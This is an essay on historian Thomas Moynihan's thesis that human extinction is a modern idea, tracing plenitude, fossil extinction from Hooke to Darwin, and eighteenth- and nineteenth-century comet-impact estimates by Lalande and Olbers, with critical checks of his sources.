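# Thomas Moynihan on deep time, fossil extinction and Enlightenment thought about the human future

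## Moynihan's thesis that human extinction is a modern idea

The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan uses "human extinction" to mean the permanent end of the human species in a physical universe that carries on without it and never restores what disappeared. He argues that nobody could think of such an event before the eighteenth century. His central question is why people told stories about the end of the world for millennia without imagining that humanity might simply cease to exist.

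Moynihan wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on the subject, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019). In 2020 he published an article in *Futures*, *Existential risk and human extinction*, and a book for general readers, *X-Risk*. The book traces present-day research on existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential) back to the science and philosophy of the Enlightenment. He has worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and is a research affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose profile of him, *Thomas Moynihan*, lists another book in progress. His main publication since 2024 is a short book from 2026 that tells the same story with a partly different explanation.

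### Extinction and apocalypse

In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, Moynihan (2020) distinguishes human extinction from apocalypse. He uses "apocalypse" to mean an end of the world that completes a moral or divine order, so that meaning and justice survive it. His distinction amounts to three tests. An imagined catastrophe counts as human extinction only if the physical universe continues afterwards, the loss is permanent, and the end has no moral meaning.

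The Christian Last Judgement fails all three. God sorts the good souls from the bad, the souls live on, and the physical world gives way to an afterlife. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, Moynihan says that if this judgement will come whatever people do, nothing is ultimately at stake in their actions. The Aztecs came closer. They believed that they lived under the fifth and last of a series of suns, and on some readings nothing would follow it, which would make the loss permanent. But the whole cosmos would end with humanity, and its survival depended on human sacrifices to the gods, so humanity's end would not leave an indifferent universe behind. Moynihan's example of the modern idea of extinction is Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a pandemic kills humanity, the world's ecosystems carry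 on, and nobody draws a cosmic lesson from it.

Moynihan calls the older catastrophes "false friends" of extinction, borrowing the linguists' term for words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. His example, in an interview with the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter, is the German *Gift*, which means poison. He summarizes the contrast as "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, whereas extinction anticipates the ending of sense". The warning is fair, but it gives historians a lot of freedom, because they can class an early text about the end of humanity as a false friend if its author later mentions rebirth.

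### The principle of plenitude

Religion cannot fully explain why earlier thinkers missed the idea of extinction, since on Moynihan's reading irreligious writers in antiquity and the medieval Arab world missed it too. He blames a less visible assumption, the principle of plenitude, which is the belief that every genuine possibility comes true. He told 80,000 Hours that the principle comes in three strengths. In the weakest version, whatever can happen will happen. In a stronger version, it will happen reliably and repeatedly. In the strongest, everything possible is happening now and always will be.

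With the recurrent version in hand, the argument against extinction is short:

1. Humans exist, so humans are possible.
2. Every possibility recurs, however long the gap.
3. So if humans vanish, they will return.

Everything hangs on the second line. Write H(t) for "humans exist at time t". The plain version of plenitude requires only that H(t) be true for some t. The present generation already satisfies it, and could be the last. The recurrent version requires that for every t there be some later time at which humans exist, and this is what promises a return. (The strongest version makes H(t) true at every t, which leaves no gap to return from.)

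In the interview, Moynihan derives the idea that humanity must recur from an old definition of the possible as "what sometimes happens", since "sometimes" covers the future as well as the past. This does not follow, because something that has happened exactly once has also "sometimes" happened. Moynihan (2026), *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, gives a better reason. People thought that the range of possible events was small and time was unlimited, so events would recur, just as someone who never stops throwing a die will throw every number again.

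In a fragment of 1715, Leibniz supposed that a book of 100 million letters could hold a year of the world's public history. Only finitely many such books are possible, so he concluded that history must eventually repeat itself, and he expected to find himself once more in Hannover, writing to the same friends. But the calculation shows only that in endless time at least one year's history must recur, not which one. The universe could run through its human years once and then repeat an empty one forever. Moynihan borrows terms from physics that fit this case. An ergodic system keeps revisiting all its states, while a non-ergodic one can fall into an "absorbing state" that it never leaves, and extinction is his own example of such a state. The second premise therefore assumes that nature contains no absorbing states, which already rules out extinction.

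Moynihan relies mainly on Aristotle. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle denies that one can truly say of a thing that it is capable of being but will not be. In *De Caelo*, he concludes that whatever always exists is "absolutely imperishable", because over an infinite past any possible destruction would already have happened. This rules out permanent loss in a different way from the numbered argument, since what never perishes does not need to return. The passage discusses the heavens and concerns everlasting things in general, so it rules out human extinction only with the further premise, which Aristotle also held, that species are everlasting. He applies recurrence to knowledge instead, holding that each art and science has reached its peak and perished "infinitely often".

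Plato also writes of fires and floods that have destroyed the human race many times, and Moynihan takes him to mean that humanity would return even after complete extinction. But in the *Timaeus* and the *Laws*, herdsmen on the mountains survive the floods. Xenophanes, whom Moynihan mentions only in passing, fits the numbered argument better. According to a later report, Xenophanes taught that all humans die when the earth sinks into the sea and turns to mud, and that generation then begins again.

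Moynihan, relying on the historian of logic Jaakko Hintikka, told 80,000 Hours that scholars who have studied the matter do not dispute that plenitude was the main way of thinking about possibility until the late Middle Ages. This overstates the agreement about Aristotle. Arthur Lovejoy, the historian who named the principle in the 1930s, thought that Aristotle rejected it. In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle describes a cloak that could be cut up but will wear out first, which is a possibility that never comes true and so seems to contradict plenitude. Hintikka's defenders can reply that the cloak is a single perishable object, whereas the principle concerns kinds of thing over all of time, and kinds are what matter for extinction. That reply is reasonable, but Aristotle's position remains disputed.

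### Lucretius as a test case

Lucretius is the hardest ancient case for Moynihan's thesis because he is as modern as Mary Shelley on two of the three tests. A Roman poet of the first century BC, he set out the Epicurean view that everything consists of atoms moving in a void. In his poem, no god judges anyone. The world is ageing and will one day fall apart, after which the atoms will go on moving.

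Moynihan argues that Lucretius only appears to anticipate the idea of human extinction, because he believed in permanence. *De Rerum Natura* itself supports this reading. Lucretius writes there that what nature produced of old "shall be begotten under selfsame terms" (in a 1916 translation), and he insists that other worlds exist with "many different peoples" on them, so there would still be people even if our world died.

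Some of Moynihan's evidence from Lucretius is weaker than it looks. The passage he read out to 80,000 Hours joins lines from two books of the poem, and its last sentence, which ends "you can have no final instance of a dying kind", reads more like an inference than like Lucretius. In the Latin, Lucretius writes that nothing in the universe is the only one of its kind, and he uses this to argue for other worlds. The 2026 book omits the sentence. Moynihan also says that the vanished creatures in Lucretius are monsters, unfit to live in the first place. The fifth book of the poem does describe monsters, but directly after them it describes animals without such defects. These animals lacked strength, cunning or speed and were of no use to humans, and others preyed on them until nature brought their kind to an end.

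Lucretius could imagine a species dying out on this earth, but he lacked the idea that it might die out everywhere. How close he came to the modern idea of extinction depends on what "permanent" means. If the loss need only be permanent on Earth, he came very near to it some eighteen centuries early. If the loss must be permanent across the whole universe, many modern thinkers lacked the idea too. Moynihan himself documents that from the 1600s into the early 1900s people went on expecting humanity to recur on other planets. The astronomer Camille Flammarion promised "other humanities" in 1888, and a Nobel-winning physicist offered the same reassurance in 1929. Moynihan can reply that one person may hold an idea long before most people do, and he can point to Baron d'Holbach, who wrote in the 1770s that if the Earth perished the human species would irreversibly disappear with it. That reply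 supports a claim about who had the idea first, but it does not show that people in the eighteenth century generally thought this way.

### Unthought or unthinkable

In 2020 Moynihan wrote that the idea of human extinction "did not, and could not, exist until a few centuries ago". A historian can show that nobody had the idea by searching the texts and finding nothing, but to show that nobody could have had it, he must name something that the idea requires and that people did not yet possess.

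Moynihan suggests that people needed a new concept of possibility before they could conceive of human extinction. On the ancient definition, the necessary is what always happens, the possible is what sometimes happens, and the impossible is what never happens, so an event without precedent counts as impossible. On the alternative definition, a thing is possible if its description contains no contradiction, whether or not it ever occurs. Theologians developed this definition while defending God's freedom to have made a different world. Al-Ghazali did so in Persia around 1100, followed around 1300 by Duns Scotus, who called a thing contingent if its opposite could have been actual at the same moment. Soon afterwards, William of Ockham imagined a universe in which God had destroyed everything except a single object, which Moynihan considers the first proper description of a possible world without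 minds.

But then the missing tool was available some four hundred years before the eighteenth century. Moynihan explains the delay by saying that medieval thinkers were sure God would never bring about a mindless world. That gave them a reason not to believe in such a world, but they had to be able to describe it to rule it out. Aquinas, writing before Scotus, was already doing this when he called a world without intellects an "impossible supposition". For the later Middle Ages at least, "unthinkable" seems to me to mean something closer to "not worth taking seriously".

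In his 2026 book, Moynihan moves some way towards this milder position and bases much of his case on evidence. He argues that until naturalists could compare fossils across continents, the hunch that lost species return and history moves in cycles was reasonable, and nobody could rule it out. He also keeps his older argument about concepts of possibility, and still calls extinction "inconceivable" for medieval authors. The explanation from evidence is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion, because people who had no proof that lost species never return could still wonder whether they were gone for good.

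### The method and the Precambrian rabbit

Moynihan acknowledges the limits of his sources. He compares the written record to the fossil record, in which most animals left no trace, and borrows the palaeontologists' rule of never treating the earliest known specimen as the first that lived. Most people in the past had no leisure for questions like human extinction, and the writings that survive come from a privileged few. He cannot read ancient Greek and depends on translations and specialist scholarship. He told 80,000 Hours that readers should distrust books in his field about as much as they distrust moral philosophy. He also does not claim to be neutral, and in the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter he describes history as an argument for action in the present.

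The most important limit is geographical. *X-Risk* keeps to the Western tradition, and so does the 2026 book, by its own admission, although it includes the Islamic philosophers. The thesis is about humanity, but the evidence concerns only what people in one tradition could think.

The biologist J.B.S. Haldane, asked what would shake his confidence in evolution, is supposed to have answered "a Precambrian rabbit", a fossil mammal in rocks far too old to contain one. The equivalent for Moynihan's thesis would be an author of 300 BC who had anything as insightful or detailed to say about humanity's future as Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020). As Moynihan grants, this test strongly favours his thesis. Nobody in 300 BC had probability theory or nuclear physics, so nobody could have written Ord's book, whatever they thought about extinction. One plain sentence by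 a Greek author, saying that humankind would die out for good while the stars went on shining, would refute the thesis despite falling far short of Ord's insight and detail.

A fairer counterexample would be any text from before 1700 that meets all three tests and whose author does not elsewhere promise a return. Moynihan says he has yet to find the full combination in any earlier religion or mythology, which suggests he would accept such a text. This test has a weakness, because many ancient authors' works survive only in fragments, and the passages that would show what they believed about a return may be lost. Émile Torres, who has written a rival history of the idea, dates it differently.

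### The four phases

Moynihan divides the whole history into four phases, with deliberately round dates:

- **Indestructible value (to 1600).** People see the moral order as part of the fabric of the universe, and nothing valuable can vanish from it for good.
- **Cosmic nonchalance (1600–1800).** People accept that whole planets can perish, but remain indifferent because they expect humans to exist elsewhere or to arise again later.
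- **Cosmic loneliness (1800–1950).** The universe begins to look mostly empty, and extinction irreversible.
- **Astronomical value (since 1950).** Nuclear weapons make extinction a matter of policy, and the survival of intelligent life comes to seem important far beyond Earth.

Moynihan now prefers to call the first "invariable" value, after Ord pointed out to him that "indestructible" covers only the half of the old belief about loss. If the total amount of good in the universe is fixed, nobody can destroy any of it or add to it. Aquinas held that God could not have improved this world without making a different one. The Earl of Shaftesbury applied the same idea to astronomy in 1711, when he wrote that the ruin of one planetary system serves the good of the whole.

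## Deep time, fossils and the proof that species die out

A fossil shell on a mountain shows that an animal once lived there. Calling the animal extinct means that it no longer lives anywhere and will never come back. Moynihan's *Don't Denigrate The Dinosaurs* (2023) describes how the Chinese philosopher Zhu Xi recognised shells in high rocks as the remains of sea creatures without concluding that any species had ended. (The essay places him around 110 CE, about a thousand years too early.) European naturalists took from the 1660s until about 1800 to establish that some animals had vanished from the Earth, and another half-century to explain why they would not return.

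### Hooke, Halley and Le Cat

Robert Hooke, the English experimenter, gave the Royal Society a series of lectures on earthquakes and fossils, which the historian Rappaport (1986) dates to 1667–1700. He argued that fossils were the remains of living things and that earthquakes had lifted old seabeds into hills. He also held that former ages had contained many species "of which we can find none at present" (quoted in Geikie 1905), and he suspected that some living kinds were new. Critics objected that a wise Creator would not let his works perish. The geologist Charles Lyell later reported Hooke's reply, which was that species might die as individuals do, and that since Scripture foretold a final dissolution in which every species would be lost, some might be lost earlier.

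In a post on the *Journal of the History of Ideas* blog, Moynihan calls this the first unequivocal endorsement of species extinction. Hooke was less certain. His best examples were ammonites, coiled fossil shells that matched no known living animal. In a lecture of 1686–87, he argued that naturalists knew too little about sea life to deny that such an animal had ever existed. But he knew that, for the same reason, he could not rule out that ammonites still lived on some deep seabed.

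The astronomer Edmond Halley described a single event that could kill everything. Halley, in *Some Considerations about the Cause of the Universal Deluge*, read to the Royal Society in December 1694, proposed that the "casual Choc of a Comet", meaning a chance collision, had caused Noah's flood. The impact would throw the sea across the land, dragging the seabed with it, and the water would then surge back and forth until it settled. Halley remarked that it would be harder to explain how Noah and the animals survived than how every breathing thing died. (Moynihan misquotes the phrase as "causal shock", which loses the element of chance.)

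A week later, on the advice of someone he respected, Halley moved the disaster back to before "the first Production of Man". In *Some Farther Thoughts upon the Same Subject*, he added that such a catastrophe might benefit the world from time to time by spreading fresh soil over ground that had hardened into stone. He admitted that destroying a whole race for the benefit of its successors might seem harsh, but reasoned that everyone dies anyway and that it makes no difference to the dead how many die with them. He kept both papers out of print for thirty years, partly for fear of the clergy.

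Moynihan concludes that Hooke and Halley both expected civilisations to return after every disaster. The texts support this only in part. Hooke did imagine a "preceding learned Age" before an earlier devastation, but humanity need not have died out and reappeared for that age's learning to be lost, and his appeal to a final dissolution is hard to reconcile with an endless cycle. In Halley's second paper, the past disasters happened before there were any people, so they destroyed no civilisations, but he did assume that successors would follow a future disaster.

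By 1750 the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat had published a theory of an Earth that goes through repeated ruin and renovation, without saying whether humans would return after the next collapse. A shocked reviewer asked whether the Earth would be "re-peopled with new inhabitants". Le Cat replied that enough animals and men already lay buried to satisfy the curiosity of the new world's inhabitants, "if there be any". He was joking, but he and the reviewer both understood the idea of an empty future Earth, which fits Moynihan's dating of that idea to the eighteenth century.

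### Deep time and eternal time

Deep time is the Earth's past and future, which are vastly longer than human history but not eternal. The belief that lost things return depends on endless time. On an Earth with a beginning, humans may have appeared only once, and recently. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that the discovery of a lifeless early Earth put an "end stop" on the idea of an eternal past in which people had already achieved everything achievable, though he points out that it did so only for this planet.

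The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, tried to calculate both the Earth's age and how long it would remain habitable. He believed that the planet had begun as molten matter torn from the sun and had been cooling ever since. To find the rate, he had iron balls up to five inches across heated until they glowed white, and timed how long each took to cool. The time rose roughly in proportion to the diameter, by about 1.8 hours per inch. The Earth is some 470 million French inches across, so an iron globe of that size would need about 96,700 years. After correcting for the Earth's actual materials and the heat of the sun, Buffon estimated that the Earth had formed 74,832 years ago. He calculated that it would become too cold for life after another 93,291 years. He used rounded versions of these figures for his history of the planet, *Les Époques de la nature* (1778).

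The method fails for large bodies, because heat from the centre has to travel out through the rock, and the time this takes grows with the square of the diameter. Buffon suspected that his total was too low, and his manuscripts allow for about three million years. But his prediction that the Earth would freeze and never support life again matters more here than his dates. Moynihan credits him with the first experimental calculation of how long a planet stays habitable. Buffon made the same calculation for the other planets and moons, and it allowed life to continue elsewhere. By his figures, life had already frozen out on the Moon, was flourishing on several other bodies and had yet to begin on Jupiter.

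James Hutton, a Scottish farmer and philosopher, described an Earth that continually renews its land. The essay *Alien versus amphibian* traces his theory to a farming problem. Rain washes soil away and the breakdown of rock makes more, but the mountains should eventually wear flat and the supply should stop. Hutton proposed that the Earth's internal heat hardens sediment on the sea floor into rock and raises it into new continents. Halley had relied on a comet to renew the soil, whereas Hutton's process was slow and continuous. He reported in 1788 that he could find "no vestige of a beginning,–no prospect of an end".

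Hutton's phrase is about evidence, and the Earth could have had a beginning that left no trace. Still, Buffon's Earth gives a physical reason to expect life to end, and Hutton's does not. A long timescale alone therefore did little to make extinction thinkable. Rudwick notes in *Georges Cuvier, Fossil Bones, and Geological Catastrophes* that many of Hutton's contemporaries also took practically unlimited time for granted, and that the French anatomist Georges Cuvier regarded Hutton's theory as one speculative system among many.

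### Cuvier's elephants

Cuvier wanted evidence instead of systems, and he found it in the bones of large land animals. His *Mémoire sur les espèces d'éléphans vivantes et fossiles*, first read in Paris in January 1796 and published in full in 1799, began with the familiar puzzle of why people kept digging up elephant-like bones in Siberia, Germany, France, North America and even Peru, where no elephants live. Some writers thought that floods had carried the carcasses north. Others thought that armies had brought the elephants, and Siberians spoke of a giant burrowing animal, the mammoth, that nobody could take alive. Buffon thought the bones belonged to ordinary tropical elephants and took them as a sign that the north had once been hot.

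All these explanations assumed that the bones came from a kind of animal that was still alive. Cuvier, who was twenty-six, challenged that assumption in two steps. He first compared living elephants. French troops had just looted the Dutch ruler's natural history collection, which included an elephant skull from Ceylon and another from the Cape of Good Hope. The Ceylon elephant's grinding teeth had ridges like festooned ribbons, while the African elephant's had diamond shapes. The skulls differed in all their proportions, more than a horse differs from an ass. So there were two living species of elephant, and Cuvier had a measure of how much two species should differ.

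He then compared the fossils with living elephants. The mammoth's jaws and teeth matched neither living species, and those of a second animal, from the Ohio River, differed even more. In the full version he also rejected the idea that a change of climate had turned one kind of elephant into another. If climate could alter the whole skeleton and the texture of the teeth, he wrote, all four-footed animals might descend from a single species, and natural history would have no fixed objects to study. He considered this absurd. His proof that species die out therefore relied on the belief that they never change, which Darwin later overturned. The proof holds without that belief, because the mammoth no longer exists, whatever its ancestry.

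Anatomy could show that the mammoth was a separate species, but not that it had died out. In 1796 Cuvier wrote only that "perhaps" none of these animals still existed. Thomas Jefferson hoped that they did. Scientific American's *On the Extinction of Species* contrasts Cuvier's lecture with Jefferson's paper on a large clawed animal from a Virginian cave. Jefferson argued in the paper that the unexplored interior of North America had enough room for both this animal and mammoths. He also rejected the idea that any species could die out, reasoning that if nature could lose one link of its chain, it could lose another and another, until "this whole system of things should evanish by piece-meal". As president he told Lewis and Clark to watch for animals thought "rare or extinct", but they found no mammoths.

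Cuvier gave a fuller answer in 1812. Ammonites might survive unseen in deep water, but the ancients had already known most of the large land animals of the Old World, and centuries of travel since had added few, so he saw little hope of finding more. A large tapir unknown to European science turned up in Malaya within a few years, so any single animal might have escaped notice. The argument is stronger for many species than for one. If each of 23 lost species had an even chance of surviving somewhere unseen, the chance that all 23 did would be about one in eight million. This calculation assumes that each species survived or died out independently of the others, but one unexplored continent could have hidden many species at once, so Jefferson's hope became untenable only as explorers mapped the remaining regions.

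Moynihan writes that Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species by 1800. This matches the total Cuvier gave that year when he asked naturalists abroad for more specimens, so it counts his claims at the time, some of which did not last. His 1796 paper names only seven: the mammoth, the Ohio animal, a Siberian rhinoceros, a German cave bear, a giant clawed beast from Paraguay, and a "crocodile" and a deer from Maastricht. Rudwick notes that Cuvier later recognised the antlers of the Maastricht deer as pieces of a turtle's shell.

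The elephant paper also complicates a story of steady progress towards the idea of human extinction, because in proving that species die out, Cuvier removed some of Buffon's best evidence that the Earth would one day be lifeless. If the mammoth was a separate species, it could have been adapted to cold, and its bones were no longer evidence that the north had once been hot. Cuvier was pleased to dispel the "gloomy ideas" of ice creeping over pleasant countries.

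### From mammoths to humans

Cuvier said little about what his discovery meant for people. He asked why nobody had found a petrified human bone, and inferred that an earlier world, which humans had never ruled, had been "destroyed by some kind of catastrophe", so humans were not among the victims. In 1799 he added that the beings alive today "will perhaps one day find themselves likewise destroyed and replaced by others". Read strictly, this includes humanity, but he did not say so explicitly, and he expected replacements. In his later account of the most recent catastrophe, a great flood, some humans survived. The preface to an 1827 English edition of his essay on the theory of the Earth lists the renewal of human society after the deluge among his subjects.

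To conclude from the mammoth's extinction that humanity could permanently end, a person had to add several premises. Humans had to be a species like the others, not specially protected by God or by their own intelligence. Some disaster had to be able to reach people on every continent, although they can move, store food and make plans. Nature had to be unable to produce humans again afterwards. And if the loss was to be permanent across the universe, no humans could be living on other planets. Cuvier's bones provide a little evidence about the reach of disasters, since they show that whole faunas can die out. They are no evidence on whether a lost species could return, and the most influential British geologist of the next generation seemed to think it could.

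### Lyell and the return of the iguanodon

Cuvier's position became known as catastrophism, the view that sudden, violent events shaped the Earth and wiped out species. Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology* (1830–33) defended the rival view that geologists must explain the Earth's past only by causes they can observe at work today. Dresow records in *Lyell, interrupted* (2026) that the Cambridge scholar William Whewell coined the name "Uniformitarians" for Lyell's party in 1832. Lyell accepted that species die out, but thought they disappeared one at a time as climates and coastlines shifted. When Whewell set out this theory, he could cite the dodo as a case from recorded history.

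Moynihan argues that after the 1830s the belief in a stable Earth obstructed research on large-scale catastrophes for over a century. The geologist Adam Sedgwick saw the danger at the time. He complained in 1831 that Lyell's method would make people deny the reality of whatever they had not seen, a serious fault when thinking about unprecedented disasters. But Dresow shows that Lyell never won as completely as later geologists supposed. By the end of Lyell's life, leading theorists were combining his view with catastrophism, and in the United States of the 1920s strict uniformitarians were a discouraged minority. The upheavals those theorists accepted mostly involved mountain building, so Moynihan may still be right about catastrophes caused by comets and asteroids.

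Lyell's belief in uniformity also led him to predict that extinct animals might return. He thought that the Earth's climate passed through a "geological year", with summers and winters that lasted for ages. When summer returned, he wrote in the *Principles*, "The huge iguanodon might reappear in the woods", with the ichthyosaur in the sea and the pterodactyl among the tree ferns. Moynihan treats this as a sign that Lyell still believed in plenitude even though he had accepted extinction, and adds that "by obvious entailment" the same would hold for humans.

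How literally Lyell meant this is open to dispute. The preceding sentence, quoted in Scientific American's *Accretionary Wedge #43*, refers to "genera" returning, and a genus can return in the form of new species. The second volume of the *Principles*, in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, allows each species only "an appointed period" on the globe. Looking back in 1863, Lyell described a "renovating force" at work for millions of years, which suggests that new species replaced lost ones. He was bolder in private. Cuckfield Connections, a local history site in Sussex, quotes him telling Gideon Mantell, the discoverer of the iguanodon, that iguanodons and their relatives "must as assuredly live again" near Cuckfield as they had lived there before. The site says that Lyell tried to guard against a strictly cyclical reading, but that many of his contemporaries read him that way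 and he had given them cause.

The geologist Henry De la Beche may have been mocking Lyell's idea that lost animals could return when he drew a cartoon in 1830 of a Professor Ichthyosaurus lecturing to other reptiles on a fossil human skull. The professor explains that the skull's feeble teeth and jaws show that it belonged to a lower animal. Historians disagree about whether he is Lyell or the Oxford geologist William Buckland, according to the catalogue entry *Ichthyosaurs attending a lecture on fossilised human remains*. Rudwick made the case for Lyell by comparing the print with sketches in De la Beche's diary. If he is right, at least one expert already found the return of lost animals ridiculous, so belief in it was no longer universal. The print also shows a world in which humans are extinct and reptiles study their remains.

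The return of iguanodons also would not imply the return of humans, because Lyell treated humanity as an exception. He argued that the arrival of civilisation had not broken the regular order of nature, because its novelty was "moral" rather than physical. If humans were never part of the physical cycle, there is no reason to expect the cycle to bring them back.

Lyell gave up that exception in the late 1850s, when he began to take his friend Darwin's theory of evolution seriously. Considering the millions of years of extinction behind him, he wrote in his private notebooks that the law must be "the same for Man & Animals". Moynihan takes this as the moment when Lyell grasped that human intellect, once lost, would not come back. The notebooks support only the narrower conclusion that Lyell accepted his own species would end, since he still expected "more intellectual beings" to succeed it.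 The historians discussed in *Lyell and evolution* connect his distress over Darwin's theory with the loss of human dignity, a worry about human origins as much as about the human future.

### Why a lost species cannot return

Moynihan's 2023 Noema essay proposes a second obstacle, which is easier to document than plenitude. For centuries people believed in spontaneous generation, the idea that animals such as mice and snakes can arise from unorganised matter without parents. One version, which goes back at least to Augustine, held that invisible and indestructible "seeds" of each species drift through the air and grow wherever conditions suit them. A French naturalist wrote in the 1720s that species which seemed to have vanished "could reappear again one day", because their seeds still existed. As late as 1819, the German biologist Lorenz Oken supposed that the first human babies had formed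 in sea slime and washed ashore.

Another scientist in the essay imagines a "universal death" of everything on Earth and predicts that living nature would soon replace itself with the same varieties. Moynihan doesn't name him, but he is almost certainly Buffon. If so, Buffon thought that while the planet stayed warm, matter could rebuild whatever had died, but that once it froze, the rebuilding would stop for good. So a belief in spontaneous generation did not by itself rule out permanent loss, though the loss would come from the end of the conditions that produced animals rather than from the animals' deaths.

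In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin explained that once a species has disappeared "the same identical form never reappears", because the link of generations has been broken. Each species comes from a long series of ancestors, and every stage depended on small variations and on the surroundings of the time. So the warm climate in which tree ferns grew could return without bringing back the iguanodon. Lyell was giving the same explanation in print by 1863. Moynihan further infers that a species lost on Earth is lost to the whole universe, since no other planet has had the same history.

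Darwin showed that the return of an extinct species is extremely improbable, but not that it is impossible. Given endless time and endless fresh starts, even an extremely improbable history would repeat itself, as Leibniz had argued about his letters from Hannover. Darwin's argument is therefore conclusive only if time is limited, which requires something like Buffon's finite Earth.

It also concerns particular species, while many people hope that intelligence would return. Moynihan cites the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver, who thinks human-like intelligence belongs to one species and should not be expected elsewhere. Darwin was more hopeful. He wrote in an 1860 letter that if every vertebrate except the reptiles were destroyed, the reptiles would in millions of ages become as highly developed as mammals, and "possibly more intellectual".

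## Comets, Condorcet and a human future that could be cut short

Well over a century before Darwin explained why extinct species do not reappear, a few writers had begun to treat humanity as a single quantity that could fall to zero. In 1679 the Dutch microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek scaled up the population of Holland to estimate that the Earth could hold about 13 billion people. In 1693 Halley used records from the city of Breslau to calculate how many people of each age would survive another year. Both men treated people as a total that could grow or shrink, though neither was thinking about extinction.

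Moynihan gives Montesquieu as an early example, saying that he wrote in 1721 of "humanity expiring due to infertility". In Montesquieu's *Persian Letters*, a traveller named Rhedi asks why the world has so few people compared with ancient times. He reckons that barely a fiftieth remain (a tenth in later editions) and that the Earth will be a desert in ten more centuries. His figures do not produce that date on any simple reading. Assuming the decline began under Julius Caesar, if the world had lost the same number of people every year, the last fiftieth would vanish within about forty years. If it had lost the same fraction every year, about a tenth of the people alive in 1721 would still be there in 2721. Still, Rhedi bases his date on a population estimate and a trend, without bringing in God.

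"Infertility" is a loose description of the cause. Rhedi's friend Usbek replies that a slightly worse plague might once have killed everybody in a day, but he mainly blames laws and customs that people could change, such as polygamy, the ban on divorce and the celibacy of priests.

David Hume answered Montesquieu in an essay of 1752, arguing that ancient writers had exaggerated the size of their populations. In The Conversation (2019), Moynihan quotes Hume as saying there that "man, equally with every animal and vegetable, will partake" in extinction. In the essay, however, man partakes in the world's ageing from infancy to old age. Hume does infer that the world's present order will end, but he expects the world to pass "from one state or order to another", which would allow for new inhabitants.

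### Lalande's odds

To treat extinction as a risk, people also needed a way to judge the likelihood of an event that nobody had ever observed. Moynihan credits Thomas Bayes with providing one, and describes his 1763 work as giving rules for judging probabilities "prior to any trials". But Bayes addressed something closer to the reverse, which was how to estimate an unknown probability from a record of past successes and failures. In the version later developed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that has failed to happen in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. After 5,000 years of history without a comet strike, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 5,002 for the coming year. That is far too high, because the rule takes no account of what astronomers know about comets.

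Halley had predicted that the comet of 1682 would return in 1758, and Crovisier (2015), in *Explorer les comètes pour vaincre nos peurs*, describes how Jérôme Lalande persuaded the mathematician Alexis Clairaut to refine the date. Clairaut and Nicole-Reine Lepaute calculated how far the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the comet, and an amateur astronomer found it on Christmas Day 1758, close to where they expected it. But the pull of the planets could also shift a comet into the Earth's path, a possibility Lalande took up in his *Réflexions sur les comètes qui peuvent approcher de la Terre* (1773).

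The odds follow from geometry. Take a comet that crosses the exact line along which the Earth travels. It hits the Earth only if the planet is at that point, so the chance is roughly the Earth's diameter divided by the length of its orbit:

12,742 km ÷ 940,000,000 km ≈ 1 in 73,800

Moynihan reports Lalande's figure as 1 in 73,000. An astronomer of 1773 could have come very close to this, because the ratio depends on a single measured quantity, the solar parallax, which is half the angle the Earth spans as seen from the sun. For a parallax of p arcseconds, the odds are p in 648,000. Observers of the 1769 transit of Venus got values between about 8.4 and 8.8 arcseconds, which give odds between 1 in 77,000 and 1 in 74,000. One edition of Lalande's pamphlet included a Latin commentary on the solar parallax.

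The calculation leaves out the Earth's motion while the comet passes. Including it raises the chance to about 1 in 60,000 for a comet arriving at right angles. More seriously, the figure applies only to comets whose paths meet the Earth's. Most comets have tilted orbits and pass above or below the Earth's path. Lalande's odds therefore don't give the chance of a collision in a given year or the chance that any particular comet will hit.

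Parisians panicked before they could read Lalande's paper. He was due to present it to the Academy of Sciences on 21 April 1773 but did not get to, and the title alone started rumours that the world was about to end. The historian of science Ilaria Ampollini (2018) explains that Lalande had called a collision "possible", and the public took this to mean likely, even imminent. Lalande knew that the chance was extremely slight but failed to stress this.

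Ampollini argues that the alarm led French scholars, perhaps for the first time, to discuss how to explain small risks to the public. They found that people respond to the size of a disaster more than to its probability, and that a precise calculation can make a remote danger seem more real. The episode also bears on Moynihan's argument about possibility, because Lalande's public seems to have understood "possible" in something like its ancient sense, as describing a thing that sooner or later occurs. I would treat this as weak evidence, since people still hear "possible" as a warning without holding any theory of plenitude.

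### Averages and due dates

In 1810 the German astronomer Wilhelm Olbers estimated that comets strike the Earth once every 220 million years on average. The interval is so long because most comets miss the Earth's path. A comet that comes nearer to the sun than the Earth does has roughly a one in a billion chance of hitting the Earth, so about five such comets a year would produce an interval of this length.

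If collisions occur independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−t/220,000,000). For a century, that is about 1 in 2.2 million. For 220 million years, it is about 63%, so more than a third of such intervals would pass without a collision. Even after 220 million years without a collision, the chance of one in the next century would still be about 1 in 2.2 million.

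Readers mistook Olbers's averages for predicted dates. The blog post *200 Years Ago* (2026) reproduces a newspaper notice from about 1826 on what its author calls "a prediction of a deadly comet impact". According to the notice, a comet would come close enough in four million years to drown all but the highest mountains, and the survivors in the Andes and the Himalayas would then have 216 million years left until the collision. Moynihan makes the same mistake in The Conversation when he writes that Olbers calculated "a precise timeframe within which to expect such an event". The confusion is understandable, because astronomers had published both average intervals like these and predicted returns, such as that of Halley's comet about every 76 years.

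The newspaper notice also reported that another comet, now called Encke's, "crosses our orbit more than sixty times in a century". The paths cross only on a flat diagram, and in space the comet passes well clear of the Earth's orbit. If the crossings were real and each carried Lalande's risk of 1 in 73,800, a collision would follow on average every 123,000 years. Crovisier describes a second error, repeated in one scare after another, of overlooking that even where two orbits do meet, the bodies collide only if they arrive at the same moment.

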